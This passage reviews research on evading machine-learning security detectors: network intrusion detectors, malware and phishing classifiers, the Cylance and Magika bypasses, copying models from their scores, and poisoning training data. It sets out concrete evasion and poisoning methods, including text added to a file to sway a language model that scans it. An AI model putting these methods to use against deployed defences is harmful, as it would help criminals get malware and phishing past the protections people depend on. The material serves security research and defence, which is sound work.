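elShehaby and Matrawy reviewed attacks published from 2022 onwards and arranged their requirements in an attack tree, a diagram that breaks a goal down into the conditions for reaching it. The goal at the top is to evade the model. Lower down, some branches are alternatives, while others are conditions that must all hold together.

The tree first divides into changing features and changing packets. To change features, an intruder must reach the feature values inside the defender's system, know which of them can change, and have up-to-date knowledge of the model. An outsider normally cannot reach those values, which elShehaby and Matrawy consider enough to make the whole branch highly impractical.

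Changing packets is harder than it looks, even though intruders control the packets they send. The intruder must keep both the connection and the attack working and deal with any side effects of the changes. They must also know enough about the detector's features, pre-processing and model to choose a useful change, so this approach shares most of the difficulties of the other approach. An intruder may guess that a detector uses common features such as duration and byte counts, but the guess may be wrong.

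Some researchers assume an intruder who has taken control of the NIDS and can read its verdicts. elShehaby and Matrawy object that this intruder could try changes until one got through, without calculating any gradients, and argue that this would no longer be a machine-learning problem.

Their claim that outsiders get no feedback is less convincing for a product that blocks connections, because the intruder can see that a connection has failed, although each failed attempt may also alert the defenders. An intruder could also buy a commercial product and test traffic on it in private. elShehaby and Matrawy answer that organisations set up such products too differently for this to give accurate knowledge. The intruder will learn a great deal from a purchased copy if the vendor gives every customer the same trained model, but much less if the product learns from each customer's own traffic.

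elShehaby and Matrawy find three routes that might be feasible: making blind changes, watching for indirect signs of how the NIDS reacts, and training a substitute model. They write "practical" in quotation marks when they discuss these routes, because each has a catch.

### Blind changes

An intruder can alter packets without knowing anything about the model. Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi tested this in 2024, according to elShehaby and Matrawy. They assumed that the intruder controlled infected computers inside an organisation. The researchers added a small, random amount of padding to packets and recalculated the checksums, which receivers use to detect damaged packets, so that the packets stayed valid.

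Blind changes can make the traffic easier to detect, and without feedback the intruder will not know. Their effect also varied a lot between models, and some had no statistically significant effect on detection. elShehaby and Matrawy still regard them as the most practical kind of attack on a NIDS, because they need no knowledge and little effort. They might be worth trying for an intruder who can tolerate a few alerts, but would be a poor choice for someone who needs to get a single connection through unnoticed.

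### Indirect signs from the detector

Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*, tried to make up for the missing feedback with side channels, which are signals a system gives off unintentionally as it works. They made slight random changes to traffic and recorded response times, lost packets, processing delays, and the NIDS's processor and memory use. They then used statistical tests to find when these measurements shifted and which traffic features might have caused the shifts. The tests pointed to duration, total packets, packets per second and bytes per second.

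Ennaji and colleagues attacked a random forest, a model that takes a majority vote among many decision trees. They had trained it on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset of simulated traffic. When they altered the features their tests had identified, the model's accuracy fell from 99.25% to 48%, and the share of attacks it caught fell from 97% to 44%. A separate anomaly detector recognised only 16% of the altered traffic.

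elShehaby and Matrawy warn that the signals also vary with network load and hardware, which the intruder doesn't control. The analysis takes a lot of computation, and the intruder has to stay on the network for a long time, which increases the risk of discovery.

An outsider ordinarily cannot see how much processor time or memory a NIDS is using, and anyone who can has probably already broken into the machine. If the sensor works on a copy of the traffic, its workload will not delay the original packets, so an attacker can learn little about it from response times. Even clear measurements might identify the features that make the NIDS work harder without showing which changes would lower the score. The four features all describe the amount or duration of traffic, and heavier traffic puts more load on any system that processes it, whatever model it runs.

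The alterations may not be realistic either. The published procedure adds a separate amount to each feature, even though packets per second is total packets divided by duration. Ennaji and colleagues say they filtered out closely related features, but all three of these remained on their list. Their results are classification scores, which do not measure whether the altered attacks would still have worked.

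### Substitute models

An intruder who trains a substitute model needs no verdicts or signals from the target, but needs data similar to the target's. In the 2023 study *Adv-Bot*, Debicha, Cochez and colleagues used this method to disguise the traffic of a botnet, a group of infected computers that a criminal controls remotely. They changed only the duration of flows and the number of packets and bytes in them.

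elShehaby and Matrawy find a serious problem with the study, which assumed that the attacker had half of the target's training data. An intruder might record some traffic from an infected computer, but would be unlikely to obtain such a large collection with every flow correctly labelled as harmless or malicious. elShehaby and Matrawy also point out that, besides the usual uncertainty about transfer, the attacker has little room for changes because the features must stay consistent.

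Several of the same researchers have since tried the method on the Internet of Things (IoT), which consists of connected devices such as cameras, sensors and industrial equipment. Of the papers covered here, *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case that valid traffic can evade a NIDS model without inside knowledge. In its scenario, an outsider studies public information about the target, builds a similar network, records traffic on it and uses that traffic to train a substitute model.

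The experiment used two public datasets instead of a second network. Both datasets, BoT-IoT and ToN-IoT, were recorded in a laboratory at UNSW Canberra. Each was split in half, with one half used to train the defender's models and the other to train the attacker's. The attacker therefore had none of the defender's training examples but had labelled recordings of the same network, which are probably much closer to the defender's data than an outsider could get by imitating a company's network. Both sides prepared their data in the same way.

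The models used 13 features. The attacker could directly change three of them: the duration of a flow and the number of packets and bytes sent. Another five, such as packets per second, changed as a result. The remaining five, which included the port numbers and the number of packets coming back, stayed fixed.

The attack resembles FGSM, but it replaces the gradient with the direction towards average harmless traffic. For each changeable feature j,

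x'ⱼ = Π(xⱼ + δ·sign(mⱼ − xⱼ)),

where mⱼ is the average of that feature over harmless flows, δ is the size of the change and Π moves any impossible value back into its permitted range. If harmless flows usually last longer than the malicious one, for example, the attack lengthens the malicious flow. The program tries changing different combinations of the three features and increases δ until the substitute model labels the flow harmless or ten rounds have passed. Because it needs no gradient, the method also works on decision trees.

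Before the attack, every model's precision and detection rate were above 90%. Afterwards, the average detection rate fell to 52% for a decision tree, 53% for a random forest and 64% for XGBoost, which builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of earlier ones. It fell to 49% for a nearest-neighbour model, which labels a flow by comparing it with the most similar training examples.

The averages combine very different results for different types of attack. XGBoost's detection of distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood a victim with traffic, fell from 100% to 14% on BoT-IoT and from 96% to 38% on ToN-IoT. Detection of backdoor traffic fell from over 90% to under 10% for every model. The attacker did not need to know which type of model the target used. Attacks built on a random forest reduced XGBoost's detection rate to 53%, compared with 63% for attacks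 built on another XGBoost model.

An intruder's chance of evading detection depends on the number of flows the attack needs as well as the detection rate. If an attack needs ten flows and the NIDS catches each with a probability of 50%, the chance that all ten get through is about 1 in 1,000. With a detection rate of 10%, it is about 35%. These figures assume that each flow is detected independently, but a disguise that works for one flow may well work for similar ones.

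Debicha and colleagues explain how an attacker could make the changes with real packets, by delaying them, padding them, or adding or withholding some. They report no test in which an altered attack ran against a victim. An altered attack may not work even if each value stays within a plausible range. For denial-of-service attacks, the program mostly changed the duration alone, often by less than a second. If a flow sends 100 packets in 0.1 seconds and the attacker stretches it by one second, the rate drops from 1,000 packets a second to about 91. The victim may cope with this weaker flood unless the attacker compensates by using eleven times as many devices.

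The features treated as fixed may also change during an attack. The attacker cannot choose the number of returning packets, but the receiver in a TCP connection acknowledges the data that arrives, so an extra packet from the attacker may lead to an extra packet in return.

The study still provides better evidence than one in which the attack can change every feature freely. It shows that a model using a small set of flow statistics can lose about half its ability to detect attacks when three of them change. The attacker could directly or indirectly influence eight of this model's 13 features. A detector that relies more on the victim's replies or on packet contents might be harder to fool this way.

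### What white-box scores measure

*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, June 2026) compares a random forest and two neural networks under attack, which the paper calls a convolutional neural network (CNN) and a long short-term memory network (LSTM). The researchers directly altered the features of flows from ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of 1.23 million flows covering harmless traffic and 11 kinds of attack. The table gives the percentage of flows that each model classified correctly.

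| Model | No attack | FGSM, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.01 | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 99.1 | 95.5 | 85.4 | 49.5 | 28.7 |
| LSTM | 99.4 | 85.0 | 68.6 | 51.3 | 29.6 |
| Random forest | 99.98 | 26.8 | 26.9 | 26.6 | 28.0 |

The random forest scored highest without an attack, but its score collapsed at the smallest change. For comparison, a model that called every flow harmless would have scored 26.9%. Raj and colleagues call the random forest's reversal the "False Champion Problem". They attribute it to the trees' sharp cut-offs, which a tiny change can cross, whereas a neural network's score changes more smoothly. They recommend CNNs for operational NIDS.

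The forest collapsed even though it faced a weaker attacker. Because it has no gradient, Raj and colleagues attacked it with examples built on the CNN, while they attacked the neural networks with full knowledge of each. Their choice of features may explain part of the result. The 30 features include each flow's time and identifier, both converted to numbers. If the people who recorded the dataset ran each attack at a particular time, a forest could score almost perfectly by learning those times, and a slight shift in the recorded time would then change its answer. Raj and colleagues did not test this explanation. A forest without these two features might resist the attack better.

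The recommendation of CNNs is poorly supported because the network that Raj and colleagues call a CNN has, as they describe it, six fully connected layers and no convolutional layer, the part that gives CNNs their name. The LSTM, which is designed for sequences, received each flow as a one-step sequence. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how either design performs when used normally.

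Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of evasion. Raj and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model mistook one kind of attack for another, although a NIDS would still raise an alert. They also altered the harmless flows in the test set, which an intruder has no reason to do and usually cannot do. Accuracy can therefore fall even if the model still catches nearly every attack.

elShehaby and Matrawy obtained results that show how misleading this can be. They trained their own models on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and attacked them with full knowledge, before going on to test the effect of daily retraining. Under PGD, the accuracy of their CNN fell from 99.7% to 58.4%, but it still caught 92% of malicious flows. Most of its errors were false alarms: the published figures imply that it flagged about three-quarters of the harmless flows. A simpler neural network kept an accuracy of 75%, with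 almost no false alarms, but caught only half of the malicious flows. The model with the lower accuracy was much harder to evade, though its false alarms would have made it useless in practice.

How much a detector's performance falls also depends on the kind of intrusion. In the experiments by Raj and colleagues, a combined measure of precision and detection rate fell by as much as 78% for scans, in which an intruder probes a network for weak points, and by as little as 0.04% for password guessing. A company can't tell from a single score for the whole test set which attacks it would start to miss.

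Raj and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether each altered list of features could come from real traffic. They consider the changes small enough that an attacker could plausibly make them, but they also list as a limitation that all the FGSM and PGD attacks would produce broken packets. These statements contradict each other, and the second seems more accurate because the attacks can change a protocol code or port number to a value that is not a whole number.

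A feature-space score can show a developer that a model relies heavily on a fragile feature, or that a new version is more sensitive than the last to the same changes. It does not measure an intruder's chance of evading a deployed product, which may be higher or lower than the score suggests.

White-box testing exaggerates the danger when the attack relies on impossible combinations of features or on knowledge that no outsider has. It can also understate the danger, because it limits the size of the attacker's changes to ε. Raj and colleagues describe white-box results as an upper bound on a model's vulnerability, but this holds at most for changes within that limit. The limit makes sense for images, where an attacker may want a change that people can't see. An intruder stealing files doesn't need to keep the changes that small and could spread the transfer over a week instead of an hour,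 which would change the duration and the data rate far more than any ε used in these tests allows.

The detection threshold also affects the result. Debicha and colleagues used a balanced mix of harmless and malicious traffic, but a company that sees few attacks may need a higher threshold, which makes evasion easier.

All four of these studies used models that the researchers had trained themselves on public datasets, and none tested a product directly. A direct test would send working attacks through the product, with its own feature extraction, rules and threshold, and would alter the packets rather than the feature values. The testers would then have to check both the alerts and what happened to the victim's machine.

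There is also little sign that criminals use gradient attacks. elShehaby and Matrawy cite a 2022 paper by academic and industry researchers who found no real attacker who had computed gradients and argued that criminals use simpler methods that work. This is weak evidence about evasion in general, because an intruder who gets past a NIDS leaves no alert to study.

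## Evading malware and phishing detectors

Malware authors and phishers can often get past a detector by adding harmless content and leaving the harmful part unchanged, so the victim still gets the same malicious program or fake login form. A program file can include data the computer never runs, a document can include comments nobody sees, and a web page can include hidden text. Adding harmless content to network traffic is harder because padding a packet changes several features at once and may break the connection.

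*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the vast majority of common file formats, an attacker can free more than 1,000 of the first 2,048 bytes for such changes without breaking the file. The file still needs the right opening bytes so that the victim's computer opens it with the right program, and some formats contain checksums that the attacker must recalculate. Because nobody looks at the free bytes, changing 1,000 of them is no more conspicuous than changing ten.

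### How added content lowers a score

Suppose a simple malware detector has a weight for each feature it might find in a file. It adds up the weights of the features that are present and flags the file if the total is above a threshold of 0. The suspicious features of one malicious program, such as code that records keystrokes, add up to 2.1. The attacker adds three features that are common in harmless programs, each with a weight of −0.8:

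2.1 + 3 × (−0.8) = −0.3.

The detector now passes the file, although every suspicious feature is still there. With only two additions the score would have been 0.5, and the detector would still have flagged it.

The negative weights make sense for ordinary files, but a feature such as the copyright notice that Holt and Raff's first detector relied on stops indicating a harmless file once attackers start copying it into malware. Lowering the threshold to −0.5 would catch this file, but it would also flag more harmless ones, and a fourth addition would bring the score down to −1.1, below the new threshold. Some developers avoid the problem by using monotonic models, in which an added feature can never lower the score.

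In a neural network, a feature's effect depends on the other features, but added content can still lower the score. If a language model examines the file, the attacker may add text addressed to the model. The main difficulty is finding out which additions lower the score. Attackers can guess, test files on a purchased copy of the product, or use the detector's outputs to build an imitation of it, as researchers did with Proofpoint's email filter. If the vendor installs the model on customers' computers, attackers can also reverse-engineer it.

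### The Cylance case

In *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber describes how it reverse-engineered the antivirus product Cylance, which BlackBerry had bought the year before. Cylance's neural network gave programs scores from −1,000 for the most malicious to 1,000 for the most harmless. It used 7,000 features, many of which depended on strings, the pieces of text inside a program. Strings are easy to add, while other features, such as the number of sections in the program, are much harder to change.

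After the model scored a file, a separate check compared the file with a few dozen families of programs and could overrule the score, much like a list of exceptions. One of these families was a popular online game. Skylight Cyber guessed that Cylance had made an exception for the game and later retrained the model to classify it correctly.

A malicious file would have had to resemble the game in thousands of features to trigger the exception itself, so the researchers instead copied text from the game onto the end of malicious programs. They hoped that retraining had led the main model to treat that text as a sign of a safe file. The score of a slightly altered copy of Mimikatz, a tool that steals passwords, rose from −852 to 999. The computer never ran the added text, so Mimikatz worked as before.

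The method worked on all ten programs on a list of the top malware for May 2019. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Claim They Bypassed Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus* reports a success rate of over 83% for a set of 384 malicious files. When the researchers added the text several times, the rate rose to 88.54%, or 340 files. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from a US body that tracks software flaws, puts the rate at about 85%. This figure appears to be rounded from the firm's results and not to come from a separate test. The notice also reports a rate of 50% in Cylance's internal testing.

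Chance in the choice of 384 files would explain only about four percentage points of the gap. The notice gives no details of the internal test, so the cause of the rest is uncertain. Cylance may have used other malware, added the text only once, or counted a success only when a file got past the whole product. The last would fit Cylance's public reply. According to SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass*, the company denied that the bypass was universal and said the technique got past one component "in certain circumstances". Skylight Cyber ran some of its altered tools on machines protected by Cylance and nothing stopped them, but it does not describe doing this with all 384 files.

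The disagreement over the success rate matters less than it seems, because a criminal with a copy of the product could alter a few malicious programs and send one that passed. The CERT Coordination Center also concluded that this would take little effort at either rate.

The researchers published their findings without warning Cylance, which released a patch three days later, on 21 July 2019. The patch added checks for tampering to the software that extracts features, removed the features that were easiest to manipulate, and changed the model to detect when a few features had too much influence. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop attacks that used the text from the game, but thought the remaining features would almost certainly give attackers enough freedom to evade the model. It based this partly on attacks against image recognition, and knew of no public evidence on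 whether the structure of files would make such attacks harder.

Cylance told the centre that it had fully fixed the flaw, but in September 2019 Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition. Cylance had said that the enterprise edition was safe, but the researchers could not check this.

BlackBerry agreed in December 2024 to sell Cylance to Arctic Wolf, another security company, for $160 million in cash, subject to adjustments, and about 5.5 million shares (Digiworld, *Arctic Wolf to acquire Cylance*). The sale had closed by 4 February 2025, when Enterprise Security Tech's *Arctic Wolf Acquires BlackBerry's Cylance Assets, Launches Aurora Endpoint Security* (2025) reported the product's relaunch under a new name. The success rates from 2019 do not show how well the current product would resist a similar attack.

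### Blurred logos and other cheap tactics

The researchers who bypassed Cylance wrote that they were not AI experts, and they did not calculate gradients. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), which elShehaby and Matrawy cited on criminals' methods, argues that criminals also prefer simple methods. The team, from universities and companies including Meta and Norton, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and misuse, and found no incident that involved a gradient attack. They then studied a commercial phishing detector, Facebook's spam filter and a contest in evading a detector.

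The phishing detector belonged to a well-known security company, which shared data from its daily operation. In July 2022, its model gave uncertain results for roughly 9,000 web pages, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked closely at a small number of the others and found tactics that phishers had used for decades.

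According to PromptRiskDB, an online catalogue of attacks on AI systems, phishers changed the style of the company's name in 25 cases, blurred the logo in 23, cropped it in 20 and left out the name in 16. The counts for all 11 tactics add up to 147. If they refer to the 100 pages that *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* released as screenshots, some pages must have combined more than one tactic.

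These changes exploit the way a visual phishing detector works, which Yuan, Rado and colleagues describe in *I can't recognize (yet)*. The detector takes a picture of the page and compares the logo or other elements with a stored list of well-known brands. If it recognises a bank's logo, it flags the page unless the site belongs to the bank. If it recognises no brand, it treats the page as harmless, since it would otherwise flag a large part of the web. A customer can still recognise a blurred or stretched logo that the detector does not match.

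According to PromptRiskDB, other parts of the company's system still identified the pages as phishing when the model failed. The researchers looked only at pages about which the model was unsure. If an attacker had used gradients to push a page's score far below the threshold, the model would have been confidently wrong and the page would not have been in the sample. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that their evidence cannot settle whether real attackers compute gradients, writing "We cannot prove it (yet)".

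Facebook's spam filter has four layers, each of which combines machine learning with other methods. The early layers stop attacks that depend on volume, such as sending many slightly different messages to learn what gets through. Deep learning is most useful in the final layer, which few events reach. The system also combines results from different layers and delays its response, so a spammer may not know which message caused a block, or that a model was involved. Lowering a single model's score would not be enough to get spam through.

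In the 2021 contest, teams had to disguise phishing pages from a detector whose internals they could not see, using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than gradient methods. A criminal who wanted to start a campaign quickly might well prefer the third-place approach, although researchers who count only queries would call it the weaker attack.

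Apruzzese and colleagues explain this by the money and work an attack requires. An attacker will choose the method that takes the least of these to achieve the goal, and a sensible defender will deal with the most likely attacks first. Researchers seldom measure either. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money, and none counted the attackers' own work.

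Their poster quotes Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, as saying that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognisable trace, not the mathematical optimisation. If he is right, making this engineering cheaper could change criminals' behaviour more than a better gradient method would.

### How criminals get past commercial email filters

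Messages that real filters missed are better evidence about criminals. Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, in *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, studied 5,181 malicious emails that had passed commercial filters at five companies between January and October 2024. Employees had reported the emails, and security experts had confirmed that they were malicious.

Half of the phishing sites used domain names that were at least about 24 days old when the emails arrived, probably because filters treat newly registered addresses as suspicious. Some emails hid the link in a QR code, which victims scan with a phone that the company's defences usually do not cover. Many phishing sites tried to detect automated visitors and hide the fake login page from them. These tactics keep useful evidence from the filter and require no knowledge of its model.

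The five companies together received over 60 million emails a month, and their filters stopped 17%. Employees reported around 500 malicious emails a month, or about 1 in 100,000 of those delivered. The true rate of malicious emails must be higher, because people rarely report an email that has deceived them. The tactics in the sample may also differ from those in emails that nobody noticed.

About 30% of the emails led to a working page with a false login form. Nearly three-quarters of these pages imitated one of the five companies' login pages, which suggests that many attackers had chosen their targets. Boulila and colleagues add that the share may also be high because employees find it easier to spot a fake of their own company's page.

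### Tests of phishing detectors on real pages

*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested seven detectors from the research literature on phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023. The largest test used 451,514 pages. Even when a page imitated a brand that the detectors covered, six of the detectors missed it 39% of the time on average. Giving the detectors more recent logos reduced this to 34%.

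Some of these misses happened because companies had redesigned their logos or websites. But the researchers also examined 6,000 failures by hand and found that phishers had evaded detection with simple changes, such as removing a logo or altering its colours. When the researchers made similar changes themselves, several models failed. Gradient attacks on the logos, which take more effort, also worked against models that the simple changes had fooled.

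The results also show that catching more phishing pages can mean flagging more legitimate sites, so a vendor can't simply make a visual detector stricter. PhishIntention raised no false alarms on 2,500 snapshots of legitimate sites, but it caught only 49% of a varied sample of phishing pages. PhishZoo caught 76% of the same sample but wrongly flagged 94% of the legitimate snapshots. These are research models, which the team retrained for the comparison, and a commercial product would normally combine such a model with other checks, so the figures are weak evidence of how much phishing reaches customers.

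Yuan and colleagues found that a phisher can also evade visual detectors by loading an unaltered logo slowly. These detectors often take their screenshot before an average page has finished loading, so they may compare an incomplete logo with their list of logos and find no match. In tests with only a quarter of the logo visible, the detection rates of PhishIntention and another model, Phishpedia, fell from 100% to 0%. PhishLLM, a newer detector, still caught 30%.

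The starting figure was 100% only because the researchers chose pages that PhishIntention already recognised. The fall to zero is still striking for an attack that needs no gradients. In a user study, the 247 participants also trusted 70% of the altered pages, although they generally noticed something odd if elements took more than three seconds to load fully.

Commercial detectors may have the same weakness. Researchers who had worked with a company on an earlier study told Yuan and colleagues that the company faced similar problems in practice. The researchers did not give a rate, and some of the pages may have loaded slowly by accident.

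### When gradients are the cheaper method

The best recent evidence that gradient-based attacks can be practical comes from Gmail. Google could not run its most thorough malware scanners on every attachment, so Gmail first compared attachments with known malware, then identified each one's file type and sent it to a scanner for that type, such as PDFs or programs. A neural network called Magika did part of this sorting. An attacker who made Magika mistake a PDF for another type of file could avoid the PDF scanner.

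Magika was an easy target because Google had published it, and Gmail used a copy with the same parameters. Nasr and colleagues, who worked at Google and Google DeepMind, could therefore calculate how each change would affect it. Magika also read only 1,536 bytes of a file, from the beginning, middle and end. The researchers altered bytes that did not affect how the file worked, such as those in comments and names. By changing at most 13 bytes, they fooled Magika in 90% of cases for each of seven common file formats.

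The 90% success rate is against Magika, not Gmail. The researchers demonstrated the complete attack with a single malicious PDF, chosen because popular antivirus products did not detect it. They had to remove the ".pdf" ending from its name, since Gmail would otherwise have sent it to the PDF scanner however Magika classified it. Gmail then delivered the file to another account they controlled. The renamed file opened normally on one version of Linux, but on other systems the attacker might have to persuade the victim to restore the ending before opening it.

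Even so, the attack used gradients against a working commercial product and avoided the much harder job of disguising malware from a specialised scanner. Nasr and colleagues accept that attackers take the easiest route, and they present Gmail as a case where that route was gradients. The attack depended heavily on Google's decision to publish the model. Changing ten bytes fooled the target 90% of the time when the researchers had its parameters, but only 35% of the time when they built the attack on a separately trained copy of Magika. Training several copies made the attack much stronger, so keeping the parameters secret would have slowed a determined attacker but not stopped them. Google has since installed a more resistant version.

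Apruzzese and colleagues knew of very few cases in which real attackers had used gradients to cause harm. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) stated that there was no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection, but it cited Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it is not evidence of a new search.

### What language models might change

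Language models could reduce the engineering effort that Berlin described. A phisher can ask a model to pad an email with harmless text or to reword it for each recipient, which leaves a filter fewer repeated phrases to recognise. None of the studies above compared how often commercial filters miss phishing emails written by language models and by people, so they provide no direct evidence that model-written emails are harder to detect.

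Any advantage from rewriting a malicious email probably depends on whether it contains a link. In the sample collected by Boulila and colleagues, almost half of the malicious emails contained no link or other web content. Most of these were attempts to start a fraud, such as false demands for overdue payments. A filter can check only the sender and wording of such a message, so fluent and varied text could help the criminal. If an email contains a link, the filter can also check the website, and rewriting the email does not disguise a suspicious site.

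Malware authors might gain more from AI systems that can carry out long technical tasks. The Cylance bypass required taking a complicated product apart and working out how it reached its scores, which few criminals can do. SpecterOps' *Accelerating EDR Evasion with LLM-Driven Analysis* (2026) claims that OpenAI's specialised cybersecurity models were effective at finding usable ways past commercial products that detect attacks on computers.

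This is a security firm's account of its own work, and it does not show that criminals have done the same or how often the evasions would succeed. It does weaken one reason to expect attackers to keep using blurred logos and borrowed text, which is that studying a product more closely takes too much work. But making that study easier will not necessarily lead to more gradient attacks. An AI system that examines a whole product may find a gap in the product's fixed rules, and the attacker would then not need to fool the model.

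## Copying a detector and corrupting its training data

An attacker who cannot inspect a detector's internal workings may still be able to copy it from its outputs, or tamper with the data its owner uses to train the next version. Attackers sometimes poison this data to make the detector raise more alarms.

### Copying a model from its answers

The attacker first collects inputs and the detector's score or verdict for each. They then train a substitute model to give the same answers. On their own computer, they can test thousands of changes to a malicious email against the substitute without alerting anyone. Emails that fool the substitute may still fail against the real detector, because the copy is only approximate.

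An attacker needs far fewer queries to copy a model that returns exact scores. Suppose a spam filter adds up a weight for each word in an email, flags any total above 0 and reveals the total. An email scores 1.2. The attacker adds the word "agenda", sends the email again and gets 0.7, so the word's weight is −0.5. Each further word takes one more email. If the filter returned only "spam" or "not spam", both emails would get the same label and the attacker would learn very little. They would have to find emails close to the threshold and test which words changed the label, which would take many more attempts. In a neural network, a word's effect depends on the rest of the email, so the attacker needs a large and varied sample even with exact scores.

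### The Proofpoint scores

Proofpoint sells a filter that checks email before it reaches a company's mail server. In 2019 researchers built a copy of one of its models from scores the product had written into emails. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* attributes the work to the firm Silent Break Security and classes it as an exercise. The NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, lists the problem in *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*.

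The scores were in the email headers, technical lines that most people never look at, so that customers' other software could use them. Normally only the recipient's side would have had the scores, but when someone wrote to an address that did not exist, some customers' mail servers returned the email with its headers attached. An outsider could therefore send many texts to invented addresses and collect a score for each.

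According to AVID (2023), a public database of flaws in AI systems, the researchers used the copy to write malicious emails that got past the live product. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) plays this down, rating the flaw 3.7 out of 10 for severity. It says the copied score was an interim one that the product did not use directly to block spam, and that most customers also had a newer engine that updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. These points limit the damage, but an attacker can still use an interim score to learn which words look harmless if that score feeds into the final decision. Neither account gives the share of crafted emails that got through.

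Proofpoint's remedy, which did not involve the model, was to advise customers to reject mail for non-existent addresses before it reached their own servers. It also told them they could remove the scores from the headers without weakening the filter.

A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) normally doesn't show outsiders its scores or verdicts, so an attacker who wants to copy it has to train a substitute model on traffic they recorded elsewhere.

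Systems that outsiders can't query are common. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Nearly half (48.1%) said outsiders could not send inputs to their model, and 39.5% said outsiders could. The number of inputs allowed was usually either below 100 or unlimited, each reported by about 16% of participants. Of 40 research papers on model copying, 25 described attacks that needed between 100 and 100,000 inputs. Only about 12% of participants reported a limit in that range. Those attacks also work where there is no limit, however, and about 29% of the systems allowed at least 100 inputs.

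### What a poisoner may want

A criminal may want the next version of a detector to miss one particular program or sender. If the detector otherwise works as before, its overall accuracy barely changes, so the owner has little reason to suspect tampering.

A backdoor attack, which plants a hidden pattern called a trigger, is more flexible. If the attacker puts the trigger into harmless training files, which the owner correctly labels as harmless, the model learns to treat it as a sign of a safe file, even in malware. *RAMP* (2026), a study of such attacks on malware detectors, notes that they allow lasting misuse with little effort once the model is in service. Skylight Cyber found a similar weakness in Cylance's product without having to plant it. Cylance may have created it by accident, if Skylight Cyber was right that retraining had taught the product to trust text from a popular game.

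Other attackers try to cause false alarms. They might want to get a rival's emails quarantined, or to make an antivirus product delete popular software until customers stop trusting it. The detector's owner may respond by making it less sensitive, which causes it to miss more real attacks.

### Why a few false reports can be enough

A spam filter might judge senders partly by the share of their emails that people have reported as spam. Suppose its training data contains a million labelled emails, including 50,000 from a large shop and 12 from a small law firm. People reported 500 of the shop's emails and none of the firm's. An attacker then gets 12 more emails from the firm through different accounts and reports them all, so half of the firm's 24 labelled emails are now marked as spam. Raising the shop's share to one half in the same way would take 49,000 false reports.

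If a sender has n labelled emails, s of them marked as spam, then k additional emails with false reports raise the share to (s + k)/(n + k). To reach a share t, the attacker needs

k = (tn − s)/(1 − t).

The formula does not depend on the size of the whole training set. The 12 false reports are about 0.001% of all the labels but half of the labels for this firm. A new sender is the easiest target, because n is 0 and the attacker can supply every label. A spammer can send mail to their own accounts and mark it "not spam" before any real recipient complains.

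Rare file types have the same weakness. If a malware collection contains nine harmless files from a specialised drawing program, adding nine mislabelled ones makes half the examples of that format false. Most models learn about a small group mainly from its few examples, even though they do not keep a separate tally for each sender or format. But other features, such as an email's wording and links, may outweigh the false labels.

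### Attacks on products in use

Some of the most advanced spam groups regularly tried to influence Gmail by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam", according to Bursztein (2018) in *Attacks against machine learning*. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not say whether any of them let more spam through, so they are evidence only of attempted poisoning.

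A company might also train its customer-service assistant on conversations that customers rated highly, and a fraudster could give top marks to every conversation that ended in an improper refund. Bursztein warns developers to assume that attackers will abuse any feedback mechanism. In one of his examples, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017. They were attacking a public rating, not a model's training data, so the example is only indirect evidence of a danger to assistants.

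Malware detectors get much of their data from VirusTotal, a Google service that checks uploaded files with dozens of antivirus engines and shares the files and verdicts with security companies. Anyone can upload a file. In 2010 the antivirus company Kaspersky tested how readily its competitors copied verdicts. It told VirusTotal that ten harmless files were malicious, and within a week and a half, up to 14 companies had declared them dangerous, Reuters reported in August 2015. Accounts differ on the details. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) says a German computer magazine created the files, and Kaspersky Lab (2015) says 20 were uploaded.

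In March 2013 many Microsoft customers complained that the company's antivirus program had wrongly quarantined code for a printer. Dennis Batchelder, Microsoft's antimalware research director, told Reuters that someone had inserted malicious code into a legitimate file. Microsoft had classed the altered code as malicious, and the original looked so similar that the program quarantined it too. Over the next few months his team found thousands of legitimate files that someone had altered to look malicious. AVG, another antivirus company, had received waves of such files about four times a year for around four years.

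Two anonymous former employees accused Kaspersky of running a secret campaign of this kind against its rivals. Kaspersky denied it and said it had been a victim itself in November 2012. Reuters had no evidence linking the company to the printer incident.

The printer incident shows that corrupted samples can cause false alarms in a product that customers rely on. It is weaker evidence about machine learning, because Reuters does not say that a trained model made the mistake. A signature written from the altered file could have had the same effect.

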